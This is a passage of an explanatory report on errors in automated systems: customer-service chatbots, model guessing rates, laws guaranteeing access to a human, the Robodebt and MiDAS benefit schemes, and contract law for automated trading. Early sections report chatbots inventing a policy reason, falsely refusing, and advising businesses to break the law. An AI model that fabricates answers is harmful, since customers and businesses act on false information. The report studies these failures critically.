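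The bot had no passage that explained the logouts, so it invented a plausible reason. This error was a false refusal, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had made Moffatt a false promise. A customer who acts on a false promise will probably come back with a screenshot. False refusals are easier to miss, and this one came to light mainly because programmers discuss their tools in public.

New York City's chatbot for business owners went wrong more often and stayed online longer. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions about its rules. ABC News' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that in 2024 the bot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that businesses didn't have to compost. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it informed its customers. A disclaimer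 warned of incorrect answers. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online, because he considered it normal for users to find faults in new technology. But people ask such a bot because they don't know the rules, so they are badly placed to notice its mistakes. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in early 2026 that he would shut it down. He called it "unusable" and listed the shutdown among measures to close a $12 billion budget gap, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

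### How often models guess, and how consistent they are

Models have become much more capable since these failures, but they still differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions, counting wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

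Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and guesses on a share $h$ of the rest, it answers a share $(1-a)h$ of all questions wrongly. Suppose two models each answer 80% of customers' questions correctly. A model that guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 118 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. One that guesses on 4% gives 8 and declines the other 192, which someone else then has to handle. A deployer with staff available to take over would usually prefer the second model. Astra ranked second on the firm's general index despite its high guessing rate, so overall capability rankings are a poor guide to this choice.

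The test covers facts that a model has to recall, while a support agent can look up the shop's policy, so the rates in customer service should be lower. The test's rates are still relevant when an agent searches and finds nothing useful, as happened when Cursor's bot failed.

Models can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. The questions were unusually hard for models because they were built from ones that some model had previously got wrong. Visual perception caused 73% of the errors, so photographs, such as the pictures of damaged goods that Kogan's customers send in, are a greater concern for deployers than typed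 questions.

Customers with the same problem amount to repeated tries. If an agent has a 95% chance of handling a request correctly and each try is independent, the chance that it gets eight out of eight right is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

A company that tested the request once and saw a correct answer would have learned very little about this.

The 66% is a lower bound, however, because requests differ in difficulty. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on request $i$, its eight-out-of-eight rate is the average of $p_i^8$ over all requests. For an agent with an average success rate of 95%, this rate is lowest when every request has the same $p_i$. It can reach 95%, its maximum, if the agent always succeeds on 95% of requests and always fails on the rest.

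*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently AI agents handle customer service requests. A language model played the customer, the agent had to follow a written policy and use tools to change orders or bookings, and a try counted as a success only if the database ended up in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but it succeeded in all eight of eight tries on fewer than 25%. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been only 2%. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, but results also varied considerably between tries at the same task. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so only this pattern is still of interest.

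A deployer can run the same kind of test on its own inquiries to find out which repairs it needs. If a request fails every time, the cause is probably something fixable, such as an outdated page or a missing tool. If it fails one time in eight, the documents are probably fine, and the deployer may have to use fixed wording, move the rule into the tool or send such requests to staff.

### Savings and reversals

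In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its customer-service chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that the average time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two. Repeat inquiries, a better sign of quality than speed, fell by 25%.

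In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Its later figures don't support the many news reports that described this as giving up on AI. In November 2025 Klarna said that its assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The company had added people for the cases that needed them, while the assistant's share of the work kept growing. All of these numbers come from Klarna, which had an interest in looking efficient to investors.

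In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

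The bank's own figure should have raised doubts, because 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine calls per person per working day, which looks like much less than a full workload. Bots tend to take the short calls. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 inquiries are simple and take an employee three minutes each, while the other 400 take 12 minutes each. A bot that resolves all the simple ones removes 60% of the inquiries but only 27% of the work (1,800 of 6,600 minutes). A company that cuts staff in proportion to the inquiries its bot resolves will leave the difficult ones waiting in a queue.

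### The right to reach a person

California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours on every customer-service channel, including chatbots and telephone lines. Infobae's *California permitirá pedir atención humana a las grandes empresas* (2026) explains that the law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, wherever they are based, and to customers whose account address is in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

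When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment for a call within one business day. After she reaches a person, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and her waits should total no more than an hour. The law also forbids companies from presenting a chatbot as human. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) lists exemptions for hospitals when they provide patient care, consumer reporting agencies and certain lines that serve only other businesses.

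Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but National Law Review warns that they may be able to base a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law on a violation. Missing the 15-minute limit isn't automatically a violation. A company acts in good faith if it has commercially reasonable standards designed to meet the limits, and the law excuses delays from unforeseen emergencies and system outages.

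Companies gained much of this flexibility while the bill was under debate. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed that a live representative answer within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that this was too rigid because demand for support rises and falls. By the time the Assembly passed the bill in May, Zbur's office was describing a 15-minute limit. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, still called the limits on hold times "arbitrary" and the $10,000 fines excessive for isolated errors by an agent. In June, CalChamber (2026) asked legislators to clarify whether callbacks would count. The final law accepts callbacks, so a company can spread a Monday-morning rush over the following day, which largely answers the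 objection about peaks in demand.

New York City's proposal is stricter in some ways and less certain to take effect. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published it on 20 October 2026. It covers any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old-fashioned telephone menus. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that it applies to any company that does business in the city (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A customer could reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without giving a reason or going through more automated stages first. CalChamber had wanted California to let a bot try to solve the problem before the customer could ask for a person.

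If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business would have to explain another way to get human help. A business that offers no such route would be presumed to be acting deceptively unless it proved otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The city originally set the public hearing for 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December as both the hearing date and the comment deadline. The rule was therefore still a proposal in early December, with no effective date.

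It also would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), so a New Yorker with Moffatt's problem would get no help from it. The city can already use older powers against misleading bots. It has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping website, over alleged junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

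Elsewhere, lawmakers and regulators are mostly still calling for this duty. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill from 2025, would make US companies disclose automated systems and transfer customers to a person on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline. In the Netherlands, the consumer regulator and the data protection authority said jointly in October 2025 that companies using chatbots must always offer customers the option of a human employee, make clear when they are dealing with a bot, and prevent it from giving false or evasive answers. They asked the European Commission to write clear rules on this into EU law, which suggests that they didn't think existing law was explicit enough.

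Business groups reasonably object that some of these standards are vague. The New York proposal would penalise companies that advertise customer service and then repeatedly give irrelevant or wrong answers. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. The proposal partly answers his question. Businesses would have to count the conversations that ended without a transfer to a person, and also those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. A customer who returns within three days probably didn't get what she needed the first time. The count misses customers who gave up, but it is easy to collect, and companies could start using it before any law requires it.

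Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether reaching a person will help if that person has to follow a script or has no authority to fix the problem. He also warns that the cost of compliance may raise prices. CalChamber had asked whether the person who answers within 15 minutes must be able to resolve the issue, and the duties that Fox Rothschild lists cover only access and waiting times. A company could meet them with staff who apologise and read out the same policy page that the bot did. New York's records would show that a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge. To find that out, a company has to follow a sample of transferred cases through to the refund or the corrected bill.

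## How errors arise and spread in automated decisions on applications and claims

A wrong decision on a benefit claim takes effect whether or not the claimant accepts it, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a customer can ignore. The claimant may first hear of the decision when money is deducted from her wages. The error may lie in the records, the rule, the form, the score, or the way a suspicion becomes a finding. Each source of error leaves different traces in complaints and case data.

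### Where the errors come from

Wrong or mismatched records are the simplest source of error. One office may record wages by the quarter while another needs them by the week, or an agency may hold an address that the claimant left years ago. Michigan's unemployment agency had trouble importing data into MiDAS, its $47 million fraud-detection system, so the system often issued fraud accusations based on incomplete information. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press revealed this, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Typical signs of such problems are returned letters, claimants who insist they have already sent a document, and errors that cluster around one employer or one transfer date.

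A rule can also misstate the law or the organisation's own policy. The outcome is then wrong even though the records are correct and the software applies the rule as written. An employee who checks the file against the manual will usually miss the error, because the manual contains the same mistake. It tends to come to light when someone outside the organisation reads the statute. In Australia, a tribunal sent some welfare debts back for recalculation, which raised doubts about "income apportionment", a method of dividing pay between benefit periods. The benefits agency, Services Australia, paused about 13,000 debt reviews, and the problem potentially affected another 87,000 files, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. A series of appeals that succeed for the same legal reason can be a sign of this kind of error.

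Sometimes the form has no category for what happened. Michigan's fraud questionnaire used multiple-choice answers that were easy for software to process, but the software had no category for an honest mistake. Certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. People given such a form leave questions blank, attach letters or phone to ask which box to tick, so an organisation can learn a lot from the calls it gets about each question.

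A score can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. US hospitals and pharmacies use a system called NarxCare to look for patients who hide an opioid addiction by getting painkillers from several doctors. A doctor may refuse medication because of its alert, although the pattern of prescriptions doesn't show whether the patient is in pain. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites a media report of a study in which cancer patients, who also see several specialists, accounted for 20% of the system's wrong flags. Such errors are concentrated in groups whose ordinary behaviour resembles what the score was designed to detect. The overall error rate can still look acceptable, so the deployer has to break it down by group. A score can also stop fitting its original purpose when conditions change, as lending scores did after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

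The last fault is to treat a flag as proof. A discrepancy between two databases is a reason to investigate, but some systems skip the investigation or count a missing reply as an admission. The organisation then cannot support its decisions when someone asks for evidence, so a very high reversal rate on appeal is the clearest sign of this fault.

### The same mistake in every file

Clerks make all these mistakes too, but different clerks tend to make different ones. Suppose two clerks check the same applications independently and each misses 5% of the errors. Only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the errors get past both. Running the same rule-based software twice removes none of the errors it missed the first time, so 5% remain. This is correlated error, the same mistake repeated in every similar case because one system handles them all. (An AI agent may answer differently on a second run and so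 catch a random slip, but it will probably repeat an error that comes from an outdated policy page.)

Most real checks fall between these extremes. If each of two checkers misses a share $m$ of errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 5% and a correlation of 0.3, about 1.7% of errors get past both checkers, nearly seven times as many as if the checkers were independent. Checks are correlated in this way when two clerks learned the job from the same faulty manual, or when an employee checks the software's result by applying the software's own rule. A second check adds most when it uses information the first did not, such as a payslip, a phone call or the text of the law.

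Correlation also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 50 clerks decide 2,000 claims each, and each clerk has a 4% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, two clerks misread it and get 4,000 of the 100,000 claims wrong. If one program decides all the claims and its programmer has the same 4% chance of misreading the rule, the average is also 4,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000.

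If two of an agency's 50 clerks apply a rule wrongly, their mistakes are easier to notice than a software error, because their 48 colleagues are deciding similar claims differently. Software treats all the claims alike, so there are no differing decisions to compare. But once someone finds the software error, the agency can correct the rule in one place and list every case it affected, which would be much harder if the error belonged to two unknown clerks.

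### Why most flagged people can be honest

Fraud detection adds a problem that has nothing to do with faulty rules. Suppose 1% of a million claimants cheat, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest people. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 cheats and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 58,500 people altogether. The share of flagged people who are cheats is

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 49{,}500} \approx 15\%$$

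The detector is reasonably accurate, but honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flagged people to be cheats. Caetano and colleagues describe the same effect in face recognition. Investigators who could watch only a little footage looked where a suspect was likely to be. Software can search every camera in a city, and it compares so many faces that even a very accurate system will match many innocent people.

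Treating silence as a sign of guilt doesn't help identify cheats if they are as likely as honest people to ignore a letter. If 30% of the flagged people don't reply, 14,850 of the 17,550 who stay silent are honest, so the share of cheats is still about 15%. Silence is evidence of cheating only if cheats are less likely to reply than honest people, and an agency would have to establish that before relying on it.

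An investigation helps far more, provided it collects new evidence. If employees investigate each flag and confirm 90% of the cheats but also wrongly confirm 5% of the honest people, they will find against 8,100 cheats and 2,475 honest people, so about 77% of their findings will be correct. But at an hour per flag, the 58,500 investigations would keep about 35 people busy for a year. An agency that wants to save money will be tempted to cut this step.

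### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, automated its handling of discrepancies between its records and tax data. Before the change, Caetano and colleagues explain, staff reviewed a subset of the discrepancies and gathered more information until they were satisfied that the person had been overpaid, as the law required. Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, a discrepancy triggered a letter telling the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient didn't reply, or the answers didn't resolve the discrepancy, the system took the pay that the employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people could have to account for wages from five years earlier.

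Suppose a person earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then nothing in the 13 fortnights she spent on benefit. Averaging would spread her annual pay of $13,000 evenly, at $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. She had correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but she would now appear to have hidden $6,500. If, to simplify the benefit rules, her payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system would claim back $200 for each fortnight on benefit, or $2,600 in total, although she owed nothing.

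The same calculation would have been right for someone who earned a steady $500 all year, so the errors fell on people with casual or part-year work, who are common among benefit recipients. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, called the method "completely flawed" and said researchers had long known that recipients' earnings were unstable.

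Robodebt's use of income averaging was also unlawful. In a test case, Victoria Legal Aid argued that the government had inferred a debt from income over a financial year, which was not a relevant period under social security law. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. The government withdrew about $1.76 billion in debts, including about $751 million it had already recovered from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

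The older form of review would have stopped most of these debts. An officer who obtained payslips for the woman in the example would have seen that she had earned nothing while on benefit, but one who only rechecked the division would have approved the debt, because 13,000 divided by 26 is 500. A lawyer who compared the formula with the statute could have stopped the scheme before it started.

Members of the appeals tribunal caught the error and rejected income averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The scheme still continued until 2019. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department didn't apply the tribunal's reasoning to the rule, so the software kept producing the same debts for everyone else.

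It took years to resolve whether officials knew that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. When Justice Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he said that the flaw should have been obvious, but he wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start. He said that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021). The royal commission later heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023).

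In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The commission cleared four other people. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions weren't admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

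Given these findings, it is hard to blame automation alone. People examined the scheme at an early stage, and officials misled some of them. Another clerk further down the process could have done little about that. But automation determined the scale of the damage. When staff had to investigate each discrepancy they pursued, their working hours limited how many wrong debts the department could raise.

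The evidence of concealment also led the victims' lawyers to appeal against the 2021 settlement, which had paid out about $112 million. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It adds $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, so the compensation averages $3,800 each. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

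The government's total cost was more than $2.4 billion, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Justice Beach, who approved the settlement, criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. He thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### MiDAS

Michigan's software claimed money back, as Robodebt's did, but it also decided that people had lied. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It ran on fixed if/then rules that the agency called logic trees, and a federal court remarked that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system could make a fraud finding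 from start to finish without any employee being involved.

The system compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. It usually made its findings at night, then sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. The notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid her, but not for thinking she had misled it on purpose. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the system demanded payment, and the agency could then take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

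Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had moved before the agency sent its questionnaires, so they went to her old address. Her case log shows changes that took place within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. and are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step, but an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The software could not distinguish a mistake from fraud. Mendyk conceded that she had reported her earnings wrongly but said it was a mistake, although she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

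The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589 cases, the software had started the process and then referred the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. Taken together, about 70% of the unchallenged findings were therefore wrong. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the combined total, so relying on appeals alone would have missed nearly all the errors.

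News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. In that review, 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Both percentages are easy to misread, because a reversed fraud finding doesn't necessarily mean the person was entitled to the benefits. The agency said that in most of the reversals in its final review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They might still have owed the original sum, but not the penalty, which could be four times as large.

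The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show how much, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. An error rate of 44% is still very high for work that involved trained people. One reason is that staff who made fraud findings could use the same logic trees as the software, so their errors were correlated with the software's.

Another reason is that the agency used a rule very similar to Robodebt's. When it had only an employer's quarterly total, it spread the wages evenly over the quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, this practice accounted for 72% of 6,872 reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).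 The federal Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get, so some reversals were made because proof was missing, not because the claimant was shown to be innocent.

Calling claimants before making a finding would have prevented many of the errors. In 15% of the same 6,872 reversals, the agency changed its finding because it had reached the claimant and learned something new. Weekly wage records from the employer would have resolved many of the averaging cases.

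CSG, a consulting firm the state had hired, had advised that an examiner should review each decision the software recommended. But under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. Disagreeing would have taken more work, which could easily have led to nominal review. CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, so not all of its advice favored caution.

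Anyone watching the totals could have seen that something was wrong. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but that could hardly explain such a low rate. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

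Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". According to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the record doesn't make clear which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she had been unaware of any real problems. She had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after nearly two years, when staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. When a federal official wrote that September that an automated system was not allowed to decide fraud cases, she still disputed that the rules prohibited this.

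As in Australia, people designed the faulty rule and some of their colleagues warned against it. But the evidence against Michigan's leaders is weaker, because no inquiry has found that they deliberately misled anyone. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

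The state itself began refunding more than $20.8 million after the review and agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million, after Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, according to The Detroit News' *Michigan to settle 2015 UIA false fraud case for $20M* (2022). Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In 2026 the agency replaced its online claims platform with MiUI, which its director says is easier to use and better at preventing fraud, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*.

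The opposite risk, seen during the pandemic, is that flagged claims sit waiting for a decision. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and hadn't paid the related claims in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Pressure to pay quickly can also weaken the checks. *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Jason Woolford, a state representative who leads an oversight subcommittee, alleged that the state had switched off a fraud check to speed up payments during the pandemic. He said that $10.2 billion had gone to recipients who included children under 15 and prisoners. This is one politician's account, but the backlog alone shows that human investigation can require many staff. At an hour per case, 800,000 investigations would take nearly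 500 people a year.

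## Concluding contracts and purchases by machine

A contract, unlike a benefits decision, needs the agreement of both sides. Yet one firm's stock system can order parts from another firm's sales system without anyone at either firm reading the offer or the acceptance. Courts and legislatures still treat the order as binding, reasoning that both firms agreed to deal this way when they began using their systems.

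### Offers that nobody reads

Judges developed this idea for much simpler machines. In a 1971 English case, Lord Denning held that a car park's owner makes an offer by presenting a ticket machine as ready to take money, and that a driver accepts by putting money in. In 2007 another English court applied the same reasoning to insurers whose software issued policies automatically, so an insurer had to honour a policy even before it knew the policy existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the best-known judgment on a contract between two computers, discusses both cases.

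Nearly all US states have put the principle into statute by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or looked at the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a sale. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include both a 1990s ordering system and a modern AI agent.

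The international counterpart is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL (2025)). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 would stop a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. A party could still challenge the contract on ordinary grounds such as fraud.

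Article 7 covers attribution, which means deciding whose act an automated action counts as, a question the rules on validity leave open. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's guide lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not know what the system is doing at each step, and cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was a surprise. This resembles Rivers's view of Air Canada's chatbot, though Article 7 only links the action to a person and leaves liability to other law.

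Article 8 offers a narrow way out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

- The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose a shop's pricing software lists a $1,200 laptop at $12 and a customer orders fifty. The shop could not reasonably have expected that price, and the customer should have realised this, so she could not enforce the sale. If the software had listed the laptop at $900, she could not have been expected to realise that the shop had not foreseen the price, because shops often hold sales. The shop would then have to deliver, even if no manager would have approved the discount.

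UNCITRAL's official text puts all of Article 8 in square brackets to mark it as optional. Some drafters had suggested during discussions that a separate provision was unnecessary and might interfere with national rules on mistake. A country can therefore enact the Model Law without this exception and leave surprising outcomes to its existing contract law.

Under Article 14 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, a person who mistypes something in another party's automated system can withdraw the mistaken part if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must give notice as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods or services. The convention excludes consumer purchases, but section 10 of UETA gives individuals a similar right. A shop can avoid such withdrawals by letting customers check their order before they pay. These rules cover mistakes by a person,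 so they don't obviously help someone whose AI agent picked the wrong product.

### Draft terms for businesses

Firms that trade with each other regularly can agree on their own rules before any legislature acts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses for this purpose, drafted in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The clauses cover only contracts between businesses, and the version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

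The draft has three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action outside the contract's limits, one that the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that deviates from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. The first is the easiest to check, since both parties have the contract. The third depends on settings that the other party may never have seen, so a firm that regrets a purchase might be tempted to claim that it deviated from them.

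By default, each party bears the legal effects of what its system does. The draft then offers four ways to treat unexpected outcomes:

- The user of the system is not bound.
- The user can object promptly, after which both parties review the action and may agree to release her.
- The user is not bound and must give prompt notice of this, but can choose to accept the action instead.
- The user can escape only by giving prompt notice, and otherwise remains bound.

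The third option looks risky for the other party. If a system unexpectedly buys copper, its user can keep the deal if the price then rises or reject it if the price falls. Only the requirement of prompt notice limits this advantage. The fourth option has some of the same problem, but at least silence has a clear result.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that continually posts offers to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades. B2C2, an English company, traded there using its own program.

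On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program accordingly. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting new orders for ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank. Quoine's platform used that list to determine whether customers who had borrowed ether could repay it. On 19 April it wrongly classified two of them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

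The best price available was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2's program calculated its prices from other traders' orders, and its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were too few orders. In 13 trades at about that price, B2C2 sold some 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

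Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The platform's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a risk notice that mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the contract gave it no right to cancel the trades. Its main remaining defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside if that party behaved unconscionably.

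Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They found no mistake about the terms, because both programs had set the price as designed. The two customers had been wrong only in assuming that the platform would work properly. The majority then considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Since no person took part in the trades, they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that.

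The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had chosen it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He did not know about the fault in Quoine's program. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but this was evidence only of what he knew afterwards. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. The court rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. Damages were to be decided in later proceedings.

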